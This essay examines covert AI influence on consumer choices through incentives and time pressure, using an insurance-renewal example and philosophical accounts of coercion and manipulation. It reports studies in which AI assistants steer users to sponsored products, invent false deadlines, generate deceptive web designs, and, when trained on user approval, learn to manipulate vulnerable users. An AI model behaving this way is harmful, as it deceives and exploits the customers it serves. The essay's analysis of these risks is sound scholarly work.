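# Covert influence of AI systems on human decisions through incentives and time pressure

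## How an AI system can act on a person's choice

Covert influence through incentives and time pressure changes what people choose without force or argument. Someone makes one option more rewarding, or leaves the other person less time to think, and hides an important part of the arrangement. The hidden part may be the influence itself, its aim, the fact that the offer was tailored to this customer, or the fact that the deadline is false.

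Shops and employers used incentives and time pressure to influence people long before computers. AI systems now do part of this work by setting prices, deciding who gets a discount, and recommending products in conversation. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) put AI sales agents on 100 shopping, travel and service websites, where they talked with more than 900,000 visitors in five months. Most such agents run on language models, which are programs that learn to write by predicting the next word across very large amounts of human text. The firm that deploys a model is called its operator, and it is often not the company that built the model.

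Suppose a customer's home insurance runs out at midnight on 30 June. On 20 June, the customer opens the chat assistant of a broker (a firm that sells policies from several insurers) and asks for help renewing. The current insurer has quoted £480 for another year.

### Beliefs, options, payoffs and time

The assistant can influence the customer's choice in four ways. It can change what the customer believes, for instance by saying, truly or falsely, that a cheaper policy excludes flood damage. It can change the options on offer by leaving the cheaper policy off the list. It can change the payoff of an option, meaning what the customer gains or loses by choosing it, such as £40 off for renewing or a £40 fee for leaving. And it can change the time the customer has to decide, by holding the price until six this evening instead of until 30 June.

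Economists' simplest model of choice has a place for beliefs, options and payoffs. A person picks, from a set of options, the option *a* with the highest expected value:

EV(a) = Σ p(s) × u(a, s)

Here *s* is each way things might turn out (a flood, a burglary, a quiet year), p(s) is how likely the person thinks it is, and u(a, s) is how good it would be to have chosen *a* if *s* happened. The formula has no term for time because it describes someone who has already finished the calculation. Real customers have to look up the flood exclusion, find the other policies and compare them, and they can do less of that in twenty minutes than in ten days. So a deadline can change their choice even if the prices and facts stay the same.

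The four ways overlap in practice. For example, when an assistant announces a false deadline, the customer has as much time as before but may hurry because they believe they have less.

Ordinary persuasion tries to change beliefs. Coercion uses force, or a threat that leaves no acceptable alternative. A nudge changes how a choice is presented, such as which policy is listed first or which box starts out ticked. An opinion piece on the OECD's AI policy site, *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, describes nudging as influence that neither limits nor forces options, and adds that the school of thought behind it prefers to avoid material incentives. By that account a £40 discount is not a nudge, and it is not an argument or a threat either.

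### Incentives, deadlines, dark patterns and reinforcement learning

An incentive is a benefit or penalty that someone attaches to an option to change how likely another person is to choose it. Examples include discounts, bonuses, cancellation fees and loyalty points. A deadline is the moment after which an option closes. It creates time pressure only if it leaves so little time that it changes how the person decides, and a fake deadline can do this as well as a real one. The strongest form is the exploding offer, which expires unless the person accepts immediately or very soon.

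Web shops built incentives and time pressure into their pages years ago, often with bought-in tools. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), a survey of 11,000 shopping sites, found suppliers who promised to create "a sense of urgency" and a plugin that generated fake orders to make products look popular. Researchers call these dark patterns or deceptive designs, meaning interface or conversation designs that lead users to act against their own intentions or interests. A countdown timer on a web page is usually fixed, but as *AI Watchdog* (2026) points out, a language model can produce manipulation on the spot and fit it to the person in the conversation.

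Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards actions that brought higher rewards. *Reinforcement learning for pricing strategy optimization in the insurance industry* applied this to insurance prices, using real data from the insurance division of the Spanish bank BBVA. It compared a system that maximizes revenue with one that does so while keeping customer retention above a chosen floor. The prices were for renewals, according to *Reinforcement Learning applied to Insurance Portfolio Pursuit* (2024). Under either goal, the customer's interest matters only because a customer who dislikes the price may leave.

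### Three ways a system comes to exert pressure

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways manipulation can arise, which could explain why a renewal assistant would hurry or tempt someone. People may use a system to manipulate others, or the system may learn to manipulate through training on human feedback or imitation of human text, without anyone intending it.

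An instruction is the simplest of the three. Operators direct a language model with a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the customer normally does not see, and they can use it to tell the model to favour certain products. Promoting those products is then a hidden objective, a goal the system pursues in the conversation without telling the person. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) gave chatbots this kind of instruction. With the chatbots, 61.2% of people picked a sponsored book, compared with 22.4% with a search page, and most did not notice the steering.

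An AI system can put pressure on people even if its operator never mentions pressure. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deception at Scale*, had language models write the code for parts of web shops. When the prompt gave no goal, 52.5% of the parts contained a deceptive design, and this figure rose by 15.8 percentage points when the prompt included business goals, such as maximising the share of visitors who buy. A broker who writes "get more people to renew" may therefore get a countdown they didn't ask for. Commercial partners can have a similar effect indirectly. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, list advertisers, platform operators and tool providers who shape a system through contract terms and default settings.

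Instructions can also limit an AI system's use of pressure. The agents in Tannenbaum's website trial were instructed not to use false urgency, false scarcity or invented discounts, and a filter checked every price and discount before display. Auditors found forbidden pressure tactics in 0.01% of the replies by the vendor's own agent. The vendor ran the study, which is a reason for some caution about the figure.

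Training is a less obvious source of time pressure. Suppose the broker tunes its assistant on the acceptance rate. The assistant varies its wording across thousands of customers, and some replies happen to mention that the price may not last. Say 36 in 100 customers accept after such a remark and 30 in 100 accept without it (the figures are made up). Training raises the probability of whatever wording came before an acceptance, so the remark appears more often in the next round, in more variants, and the most effective variants spread. Nobody has to think of the tactic or decide to rush customers, and the assistant needs no wish to deceive. Because the training uses only acceptances, it reinforces the remark whether or not the price is about to lapse.

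Commercial systems learn in much this way. Tannenbaum's sales agent trained on 190,000 pairs of seller replies from matching points in conversations. In each pair, the preferred reply came before progress towards a sale and the other came before a stall or an exit. The company added 34,000 examples to teach limits, such as not offering discounts outside the shop's policy. A version without those examples scored 7.13 out of 10 on a sales benchmark, against 7.01 for the version with them. That gap is within the margin of error, but the examples did not raise the sales score. They did improve results on a test of handling customers within store policy, where the full version managed 73% of tasks and the version without them managed 58%.

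Carroll and colleagues use a diagram of what affects what to describe when training can push a system in this direction. If a path leads from the system's action to its reward through the person's behaviour, the system can earn reward by changing that behaviour. They call this an incentive too, but they mean a feature of the training, not an offer to a customer. The renewal assistant has a short path, from its message to the customer's acceptance to its reward. A video feed that its owner tunes on clicks or watch time also has one. Such a path does not guarantee pressure. The system may have too little data or capacity to find the tactic, or too little power over people for it to work. A system that optimises only the next click also has fewer opportunities to use pressure than one that optimises over months.

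The drift does occur in simulations, but its strength varies widely. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tuned two small language models on the sales pitches that simulated shoppers preferred. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to 1.43% in one model and from 2.28% to 2.41% in the other, despite instructions to stay truthful. The first model won almost no extra sales, which doesn't fit a simple trade of honesty for revenue. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found a stronger effect. Models trained on simulated users' approval learned to identify the vulnerable 2% of users and manipulate them, while behaving properly towards everyone else.

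An AI system can learn tactics that nobody planned, and these need not involve pressure. The seller in *Learning to Sell* (2026) was rewarded for its total surplus across several products. It learned to find out what buyers would pay and to match goods to the buyers who valued them most, although the reward specified neither tactic. Training can also favour pressure by mistake. A developer may train the system on simulated customers, who give in too easily according to *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026). After a hard push to close the sale, 18.9% of real users resisted, compared with 10.7% of simulated ones. The gap is barely statistically significant, but if it holds, a seller trained on such customers will learn to push even where pushing loses real sales.

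The remaining source is human text. Language models learn from writing that includes sales copy and shop pages with countdowns, and they can learn to use the same tactics. In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024) had 20 people ask ChatGPT, in neutral words, for web pages that would win more sales or newsletter sign-ups. All 20 got at least one deceptive design, and the pages included timers, limited-time offers and fake reviews. Because the requests stated a business goal, the results could reflect instruction as well as imitation. The 52.5% that Chen and colleagues found without any stated goal is stronger evidence of imitation. The copying is far from exact, though. On shop sites that humans designed, 91% of deceptive designs belonged to a class that includes urgency and low-stock messages, compared with 14% in the generated code, where misleading layout and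 colour were most common.

This pressure is less common in ordinary chat. *DarkBench* (2025), a test for dark patterns in chatbots, left out fake urgency because chatbots seldom used countdowns or time-limited offers. Tannenbaum (2026), in *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)*, searched 279 first replies to people who had asked for a recommendation or for help with a purchase, and found no phrases such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". The search used a narrow word list, and the conversations ended in July 2025. Still, a general assistant without a sales goal seems to do little on its own to push people to complete a purchase, so a renewal assistant's deadline more likely comes from its instructions or tuning.

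### Four versions of one renewal

The customer with the £480 quote might meet any of the following.

| Version | What the customer reads | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| True deadline | Renew by midnight on 30 June, or the house will have no cover. | The policy does end then. |
| Invented deadline | The £480 price holds for the next 20 minutes. | The insurer will honour £480 until 30 June. |
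| Tailored discount | £40 off for renewing. | The discount is real. The assistant offers it because the customer has missed two payments and mentioned being short of money. |
| Hidden reward | Renewing looks like the best choice. | The insurer pays the broker £30 for every renewal and nothing for a switch. |

The customer needs to know the true deadline, and an assistant that did not mention it could leave the house uninsured. But the assistant can still choose when to send the reminder. It can do so on 20 June, which leaves ten days to compare policies, or late in the evening on 30 June, which leaves almost no time.

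The customer cannot easily check the invented deadline from inside the chat. They also cannot tell where it came from, because the message would read the same whether the broker ordered it, optimising for the acceptance rate favoured it, or the model picked it up from shop pages.

The tailored discount offer contains no false statement, and the customer who takes it pays £440 instead of £480. But the customer does not learn why the offer came, or whether people without money worries got a bigger one or none. Insurers have a commercial reason to make such distinctions. BCG's *Always On Retention*, a consultancy's advice to the industry, presents AI as a way to work out which customers to keep and how much to spend on keeping them.

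The £30 is also an incentive, but it goes to the broker and leaves the customer's payoffs unchanged. It influences the customer's decision through the assistant's advice, including which policy the assistant puts first and which drawback it mentions. The recommendation may even be correct. Jenkins and colleagues give a similar example from health. An AI agent that prompts someone to stand up because their vital signs suggest a risk may be acting in that person's interest, but the same prompt may be exploitative if its main purpose is to meet an insurer's rules on behaviour.

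## Offers, threats and pressure short of coercion

A £40 discount for renewing and a robber's demand for money both attach a consequence to a person's choice. Most people would call the robbery coercion and the discount ordinary trade, but philosophers have found it hard to say exactly what separates them. Influence short of coercion may still be manipulation, and the main definitions of manipulation differ on whether deadlines and discounts count.

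### Threats, offers and the baseline

Much of the modern debate goes back to a 1969 essay by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified list of his conditions. Under these conditions, the broker in the renewal example coerces the customer if it aims to stop them switching insurers and tells them that switching will have a consequence that makes it less attractive than staying. The customer must also believe this and stay, partly to avoid the consequence. Conditions of this kind cover a robbery but, read literally, they also cover a discount that the customer forfeits by leaving.

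The usual way to tell a threat from an offer is to compare the proposal with a baseline, meaning what would have happened without it. Every proposal leads to one outcome if the person accepts and another if they refuse. If the outcome the person likes less is worse than the baseline, the proposal is a threat. Otherwise, it is an offer. A robber makes a threat because a victim who keeps their wallet gets hurt, and people who keep their wallets normally don't. A travel agent makes an offer because someone who turns down a package holiday has no holiday, as before.

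It is much less clear what the baseline should be. Nozick described it as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", and "expected" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Kiener, in *Coercion*, calls these the statistical and the moral baseline. In Nozick's best-known example, the two baselines give different results. An owner beats a slave every morning for no reason, and one day promises to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. A slave who refuses gets the usual beating, so by the statistical baseline this is an offer. By the moral baseline it is a threat, because the owner ought not to beat the slave at all. Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers, and since the slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, he counts the proposal as a threat.

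*Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) discusses another of Nozick's cases, in which the same rule selects the statistical baseline, meaning what usually happens. A dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 starts demanding an unpleasant favour as well. Even if the dealer morally ought to supply nothing, the addict prefers the old deal to getting nothing, so the old deal is the baseline and the worse new terms are a threat.

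Using people's preferences as the baseline for telling threats from offers gives the wrong result in other cases. Most people would prefer free electricity, so a company that cuts off customers who don't pay would count as threatening all of them. A seller's past conduct is not a reliable baseline either. Zimmerman cites Harry Frankfurt's point that it would turn an ordinary price rise into a coercive threat. If the buyer can get a better price elsewhere, the higher price is merely a poor offer.

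In a 1987 book on coercion, Alan Wertheimer used a moral baseline to define threats. He held that a proposal is a threat if it would leave someone worse off than they ought to be, which often means violating their rights, and that it coerces only if they have no reasonable choice but to give in. Kiener gives two cases that favour this kind of view. "Sleep with me or I will fire you" seems coercive, while "do your job or I will fire you" does not. But a police officer who tells a gunman to drop the weapon or be shot also seems to be coercing him, even though the officer is acting lawfully.

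Zimmerman objects that a moral baseline explains coercion by its wrongness, when people think coercion is wrong because it takes away freedom. If they must first decide who is violating whose rights, calling something coercion adds little to what they already know. He instead asks what the person could have had if the proposer were not holding them back. An employer who offers a pittance to someone stranded on an island may be exploiting them. If the employer has also been preventing anyone from building a boat, Zimmerman calls the offer coercive.

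### "This discount ends tonight"

Suppose the renewal assistant writes, "£40 off if you renew today. This discount ends tonight." The customer can pay £440 today or £480 tomorrow. The £40 difference can be described as a reward for renewing today or a penalty for waiting, and both descriptions fit the prices equally well.

If renewals with this broker normally cost £480, waiting leaves the customer where they would have been anyway, and the message is an offer. If the broker runs the discount all year and almost everyone pays £440, the message is a threat by the statistical baseline, although Frankfurt would call it a price rise. If the insurer has already promised £440 until 30 June, the customer has a right to that price, and the message is a threat by the moral baseline too. The customer's preferences don't help much in telling an offer from a threat, since the customer would prefer £440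 with no deadline and £300 even more.

On Zimmerman's approach, it matters what the customer could get without the broker's interference. If they can easily buy similar cover elsewhere, the proposal is at worst unattractive. An assistant that leaves cheaper policies off its list makes the alternatives harder to find, which makes the case slightly more like the island example. The two are still very different, because the customer can open another website.

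The deadlines from the renewal example are easier to classify. A reminder that cover ends at midnight on 30 June describes what will happen anyway, and the insurer owes nobody free cover after that. The insurer will honour £480 until then, so a customer who really lost that price after 20 minutes, as the invented deadline claims, would be worse off by either baseline. If the broker presents the withdrawal as its own decision, it is making a threat and bluffing. If the assistant says that the insurer will withdraw the price, it is giving a false warning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion notes that a false warning arguably violates someone's autonomy but does not seem to be coercion.

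Even a genuine threat may be too small to coerce. Zimmerman expresses this as a threshold:

u(A and not-T) − u(not-A and T) ≥ n

Here A is doing what the proposer wants, T is the threatened consequence, u is how good each outcome is for the person, and n is the smallest difference between u(A) and u(T) that counts as coercion. Handing over a wallet is better than being killed by far more than any sensible n. Handing it over is worse than having your shoelaces tied together, so in that case the difference is below zero. Zimmerman admits that he has no clear view on whether a person who pays $199 to keep ink off a $200 blazer is coerced.

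In the discount example, A is renewing tonight and T is losing the £40 discount. If the customer would otherwise renew tomorrow, the difference is £40. If another insurer sells the same cover for £430, the difference is minus £10, so the customer does better by refusing. Both figures are far below the one in the robber example.

Joel Feinberg measured coercion by the pressure a person feels, and on his account offers can coerce as well as threats. One of his examples is a millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother sleeps with him. A customer who has missed two payments may feel real pressure from a threat to withdraw a £40 discount, but they can usually still buy from another insurer, which is an acceptable alternative. The threat would be more serious for someone whose policy ends in an hour and whom no other insurer will cover.

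### Incentives and nudges

In *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the idea, wrote that a nudge must not forbid any option or significantly change people's economic incentives. A £40 discount on a £480 bill probably fails this definition, because it cuts the price by about 8%. A real 20-minute deadline also fails, because it removes an option when the time is up. A fake deadline removes no option and changes no price, so it might satisfy a literal reading of the definition, but the usual defences of nudging don't justify lying about the price.

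One common defence is that some influence is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which the philosopher Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, gives the example of a cafeteria manager, who has to put some food at eye level. Noggle doubts that this justifies much. Passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a job applicant to bump a rival off the train on the way to an interview. The defence is weaker still for incentives. An insurer has to charge some price, but it doesn't have to base that price on whether a customer replies within 20 minutes or has missed payments.

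Thaler and Sunstein meant nudges to help people make better choices. A company offers a renewal discount to keep the customer, whether or not renewing is good for them. Someone who ignores a nudge can usually take another option on the same terms as before, while someone who refuses a £40 discount loses that money.

One advantage of incentives is that a customer can see a £40 discount, for example, and decide what it is worth to them. Critics of nudges worry that many of them work through biases people don't notice. Incentives therefore have to be defended or criticised separately from nudges.

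### Manipulation as interference with reasoning

A discount or deadline that is neither coercion nor a nudge may still be manipulation. Philosophers have tried to define manipulation by its effect on reasoning, its use of tricks or its use of pressure.

Joseph Raz held that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". This fits a surgeon who tells a patient that 90% survive an operation and doesn't mention that 10% die. The wording makes patients more likely to agree, but the operation is the same. Raz's account doesn't fit emotional blackmail. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a husband who tells his wife to eat the food he cooked or he will hurt himself. Klenk treats this as a textbook case of manipulation, even though the husband has changed his wife's options, since she can no longer refuse the meal without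 the risk that he will hurt himself.

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that manipulation doesn't have to bypass or damage someone's reasoning. In one of his cases, a politician who doubts that God exists quotes Scripture to win religious voters. The plan works only because the voters reason competently from what they hear. In another, a man wants to inherit from his cousin, who believes that life would be worthless without God, so he gives the cousin the best available arguments for atheism. The cousin thinks them through carefully and kills himself. Gorin concludes that people can manipulate others using only good reasons and sound arguments.

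Gorin later defined manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. That seems to cover the would-be heir, who chose the arguments for their effect on the inheritance. In 2025, Massimo Renzo defined it similarly, as intentionally interfering with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they do the wrong thing or do the right thing for the wrong reason. This fits the religious voters well, because the politician uses their own reasoning to mislead them. The blackmailed wife is harder to fit, because if she eats the meal to keep her husband safe, she is responding to a good reason.

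The encyclopedia entry also raises the problem of which reasons should count in definitions like these. A customer who has never heard of a cheaper policy may respond well to the reasons that follow from what they know, but badly to the reasons that follow from the facts.

### Manipulation as trickery

Noggle's early definition, from 1996, is that manipulation is the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, and fear falls short if there is nothing to be afraid of. Attention can also go wrong, by dwelling on something that hardly matters to the decision.

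Claudia Mills describes manipulation as offering someone bad reasons disguised as good ones, while knowing that they are bad. On Anne Barnhill's account, manipulation makes a person fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that are typically against their own interest, or probably are in that situation.

Iago, in Shakespeare's *Othello*, is a clear example of manipulation by trickery. He gives Othello false beliefs, groundless suspicions and unwarranted jealousy. Peer pressure is harder to explain as trickery. Klenk imagines a student who hates drinking but lives in a cheap fraternity house and feels he must drink to keep his room. The student may be right about what the others want and what will happen if he refuses, so it is hard to say what he has been tricked into believing or feeling.

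### Manipulation as pressure

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King started from influence that falls between persuasion and coercion. In their example, a doctor makes it clear that they will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't persuaded that the drug is best, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Refusing would be awkward, though not overwhelmingly hard. Faden and her colleagues count cases like this as manipulation.

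Feinberg used a similar scale for ways of getting people to act, running from outright compulsion through coercive pressure down to manipulation, persuasion, enticement and simple requests. For Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, influence becomes manipulative when the influencer mainly aims to get someone's agreement by deliberately using features of that person's motivation, rather than to convince them in good faith. They reserved "coercion" for incentives so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them.

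These accounts fit nagging, peer pressure and a doctor's disapproval. They leave out pure trickery, such as Iago planting a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspicious. This omission is less serious than it sounds, because most of these writers were describing only one kind of manipulation.

Incentives raise the baseline problem again. Pressure tactics penalise refusal, but whether the customer who turns down £40 off has been penalised or has missed a gain depends on the normal price, which the threat and offer test could not determine.

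### Combined definitions

Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition covers both kinds of manipulation, Iago's and the fraternity's. He first proposed that people manipulate by deception, by pressure or by playing on a supposed weakness. He then dropped pressure as a separate item because he thought it manipulative only when someone aims it at a weakness that will make the target give in.

Rudinow's account fits one person in his own main example less well. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, retells the story of Smith, who wants a bed in a psychiatric clinic. The admitting officer refuses, so Smith announces that he will climb a water tower and make a scene. He does, and the police bring him back and recommend a night's observation. Smith has fooled the police, but the admitting officer knows what he is doing and has to admit him anyway. The officer seems more cornered than deceived or exploited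 through a weakness.

Defining manipulation as trickery or pressure also leaves unexplained why the two should count as the same thing. Noggle (2020), in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, argues that both are attempts to get someone to make a mistake. Trickery makes people believe or feel something faulty. Manipulative pressure, he argues, works only if the person acts against their own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia, or weakness of will. A teenager who thinks smoking is a bad idea but smokes to stop the teasing fits this well. A patient who takes a drug to keep the doctor happy may not, because if the patient has decided on reflection that the relationship is worth it, there is no weakness of will and perhaps no mistake. Noggle most recently defended the theory in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026).

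Other philosophers think manipulation cannot be defined. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that it has many typical features, including deception, pressure and shrewdness, but that no single one is necessary or sufficient.

### The renewal under each definition

The table applies the definitions to the three versions of the renewal. It assumes that the assistant sends the true reminder on 20 June.

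| Definition of manipulation | True deadline | Invented deadline | Tailored discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perverting how someone decides (Raz) | No | Yes | No, because it changes a payoff |
| Deliberately failing to track reasons (Gorin) | No | Yes | Yes, if the assistant cares only about what works |
| Interfering with responses to reasons (Renzo) | No | Yes | Only if it is meant to distort the decision |
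| Trickery (early Noggle, Mills, Barnhill) | No | Yes | Only if it creates a false impression |
| Pressure (Faden and colleagues, Kligman and Culver) | No | Yes | Possibly |
| Deception or playing on a weakness (Rudinow) | No | Yes | Yes, if being short of money is a weakness |
| Getting someone to make a mistake (later Noggle) | No | Yes | Only if the aim is a mistaken choice |

These philosophers agree about the invented deadline, but they could disagree about a real one. Suppose the broker really does raise the price to £520 after 20 minutes. The customer no longer believes anything false, so the deadline is not a trick. The pressure remains, and Faden and her colleagues could still call it manipulation. On Raz's definition it would not be, because the broker has now changed one of the customer's options. On Noggle's later account, the answer depends on whether the broker is trying to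 make the customer accept against their better judgement. A rule that banned only false deadlines would therefore satisfy some of these philosophers and leave others with much the same complaint.

Mentioning the true deadline can also count as manipulation if the broker deliberately holds the reminder back until late on 30 June. Renzo's definition easily covers this case, since the broker is interfering with the customer's attempt to find out which policy is best. The case is harder to explain on the trickery accounts, because the customer may have no false beliefs and may only lack a belief about the cheaper policy.

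The definitions differ most on the tailored discount. Feinberg's scale lists enticement separately from manipulation, and £40 off is an enticement. Kligman and Culver might call it manipulation, because the assistant picked this customer for their money worries and is using those worries to pressure them. But a customer who is short of money may be right to take the £40, and then it's hard to find the mistake that manipulation requires on Noggle's later account.

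Part of the disagreement is whether changing someone's situation can be manipulation at all. Noggle separates psychological manipulation, which works on a person's state of mind, from situational manipulation, which changes their circumstances. Smith used psychological manipulation on the police and situational manipulation on the admitting officer. One kind of situational manipulation makes it rational to do what the manipulator wants, as a real discount does. Mills would not call the discount manipulation, because she reserves the word for attempts to change someone's state of mind. Her distinction is hard to apply to the blackmailing husband, who changes his wife's situation and works on her feelings with the same sentence.

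These accounts are harder to apply when the influencer is an AI system. Mills's manipulator knows that the reasons are bad, and Renzo's interferes intentionally. A renewal assistant that learned its false deadline from acceptance rates may lack both the knowledge and the intent, and so may the broker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation lists several possible responses. Philosophers can drop the requirement of intent, keep it and deny that such a system manipulates anyone, or say that the system manipulates in a looser sense. They can also define manipulation by a lack of concern for how the influence works, as Klenk does, or count the system as manipulative if its designers took too little care to prevent manipulation. On that last view, a broker who tunes an assistant on acceptances and never checks what it tells customers about deadlines could be responsible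 for manipulation that nobody planned.

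## What makes an influence covert

Whether an influence is covert depends on what the person being influenced knows, while trickery and pressure are things a manipulator does. Suppose the renewal assistant shows the customer a countdown that reads "£40 off, 20 minutes left". Most people would guess that it is meant to hurry them, but the broker can still hide almost everything else about it.

### What the customer doesn't know

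A broker could hide any of these five parts of an influence from a customer.

| Hidden part | In the renewal | How the customer might find out |
|---|---|---|
| That influence is happening | The assistant puts the cheapest policy last, where few people look. | Sorting the policies by price |
| Whose aim it serves | The insurer pays the broker £30 for each renewal. | Asking the broker how it earns its money |
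| That it is tailored | Only customers who have missed payments see the countdown. | Comparing screens with other customers |
| That the stated reason is false | The insurer will honour the price until 30 June. | Ringing the insurer, or waiting 21 minutes |
| What other people get | Some customers get £60 off and no countdown. | Comparing offers with other customers |

The last four rows can all apply to the countdown, even though it is visible. Each can apply without the others. For example, if the insurer really does withdraw the price after 20 minutes, the stated reason is true, but the broker may still be hiding its £30 and the fact that only some customers see a timer.

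Customers find it especially hard to discover whether an offer was tailored to them and what other people were offered, because nothing in their own conversation reveals either. Everyone who visits a web page with a fixed countdown sees the same thing, so one suspicious visitor can warn the others, whereas customers who talk privately to an assistant have no common page to refer to.

A reasonable test of whether an omission makes an influence covert is whether the missing fact would give the customer a good reason to choose differently or check further. An undisclosed £30 commission on a recommended product would meet this test, because it is a reason to doubt the recommendation. Not every omission does. Shops rarely tell customers what they paid for their stock, and few people would call that a hidden influence.

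People can also notice an influence but not its effect on them. A customer may watch the timer run down without realizing that they have stopped comparing flood cover.

### Manipulation as hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) argue in *Online Manipulation* that manipulation is at its core hidden influence, "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power". Their cases include advertising to vulnerable teenagers, software that nudges workers, and psychological profiling of voters. Their 2019 paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide.

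In a passage that Klenk (2021) quotes in *(Online) manipulation*, they count an influence as hidden only if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting their decision. They also count only successful attempts as manipulation, so if the target notices the influence, the manipulator has tried and failed.

Klenk rejects this account but gives a good reason for finding it attractive. If an influence is completely open and the target goes along with it willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong. If they go along unwillingly, the case starts to look like coercion. Hidden influence falls between these cases because the target acts willingly but doesn't know what is steering them.

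The account is also clearer about the tailored discount than most of the trickery definitions are. The customer has no easy way to learn that the assistant picked them because of their missed payments. If being short of money makes them easier to steer, the assistant seems to be covertly targeting a weakness.

Susser and his co-authors' claim about the harm is more open to dispute. They think online manipulation can cost people money but does deeper damage to their autonomy, meaning their ability to run their own lives. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous. On their view, researchers have to test whether a manipulative technology reduces autonomy and cannot infer this from the definition of manipulation.

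### Nagging, guilt trips and other open cases

Nagging is a problem for the hidden-influence account because it works only if the target notices it. Peer pressure is a similar problem, because a student who drinks to keep his room in the fraternity house knows what the others want and what they are doing to get it.

Klenk collects further cases. In one, from Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In another, from Gorin, a man who wants a promotion tries to make his rival, a recovering alcoholic, start drinking again. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and does not hide his reason. She relapses and loses the promotion.

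Klenk's own example is closer to what an AI system might do. A specialist in online marketing who hadn't planned to have children is about to turn 30 and starts seeing adverts for baby products. She knows exactly how the targeting works and tries to ignore the adverts, but she begins to have doubts anyway.

A defender of the hidden-influence account could reply that something is still hidden from her, such as the moment when an advert affects her mood. But people seldom observe their emotions changing, so on this view almost any emotional influence would count as hidden, including the father's guilt trip, and hiddenness would no longer distinguish manipulation from other kinds of influence.

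Klenk also objects to what the hidden-influence account implies about people who see through a trick. If a car salesperson plays on a buyer's pride by asking what colleagues would think of the car, and the buyer spots the tactic, the account implies that no manipulation took place. Klenk thinks whether manipulation occurred should not depend on the buyer. He adds that the account could put the blame on victims who might have noticed, and could encourage governments to educate the public when they should be restraining the manipulators.

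This argument is weaker than his examples. Whether a con artist deceives anyone also depends on whether the victim believes the story, and nobody concludes that the victim is to blame or that a con artist who fails is innocent. Susser and his co-authors can likewise condemn the salesperson's attempt at manipulation. The guilt trip is harder for them to explain, because it works even though the daughter understands it.

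### Manipulation as careless influence

Klenk instead defines manipulation as careless influence. On his definition, an influencer acts manipulatively if they use a method to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method reveals to that person any reasons there may be for doing so. One can test for this by asking whether the influencer would have chosen the same method if it had revealed no reasons at all.

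On Klenk's account, whether a message is manipulative depends on why the sender chose it. A broker isn't being manipulative if they remind a customer that cover ends on 30 June so that the customer knows the house is about to lose its insurance. Another broker may send the same reminder because that wording raised renewals last year, and would have sent a photograph of a burning house if that had worked better. This broker is manipulating the customer, even though the reminder is true and useful.

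Under Klenk's definition, someone can care about a customer's welfare and still manipulate them. He counts parents who coax small children, and designers of nudges, as manipulative when they want a good result but don't mind whether their method helps the other person see why it is good. He accepts that much ordinary selling also counts, but holds that manipulation isn't always wrong. This position is consistent, but it makes the definition less useful to a broker deciding which messages to stop sending.

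The account fits especially well with systems that learn from results. Tuning an assistant on acceptance rates reinforces any wording that raises them, whether it informs customers or frightens them. In 2021 Klenk suggested that machines might be unable to influence people in any other way, since most could not grasp cause and effect, let alone reasons. That argument is now out of date, because current language models can explain a policy's advantages and drawbacks. It matters more now whether the operator rewards a model for giving such explanations or only for making the sale.

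### Covert influence without human intentions

Most philosophers think that manipulators must intend something. *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) repeats an example from the philosopher Marcia Baron, in which someone apologises for manipulating a friend and says they hadn't realised they were doing it. The apology sounds odd, and Baron takes this to show that people don't manipulate by accident. Kate Manne, however, thinks that unwitting manipulation is possible.

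If manipulation requires intent and software has none, an AI system can only be a tool used by a human manipulator. This definition does not cover an assistant that has learned to present a false deadline nobody planned.

Carroll and colleagues find that ideas of manipulation vary along four factors: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Their own definition, written for AI systems, uses the first three. They call a system manipulative when its behaviour looks like the deliberate and covert pursuit of an incentive to change someone. Because the definition depends on how the behaviour looks, an observer can apply it without deciding whether the system has a mind.

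The observer looks at the system's training to identify the incentive. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which applies the same factors to European law, explains that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour leads to more reward, or less loss, during training. The renewal assistant got more acceptances when it said that the price might not last, so training on acceptances gave it an incentive to say so.

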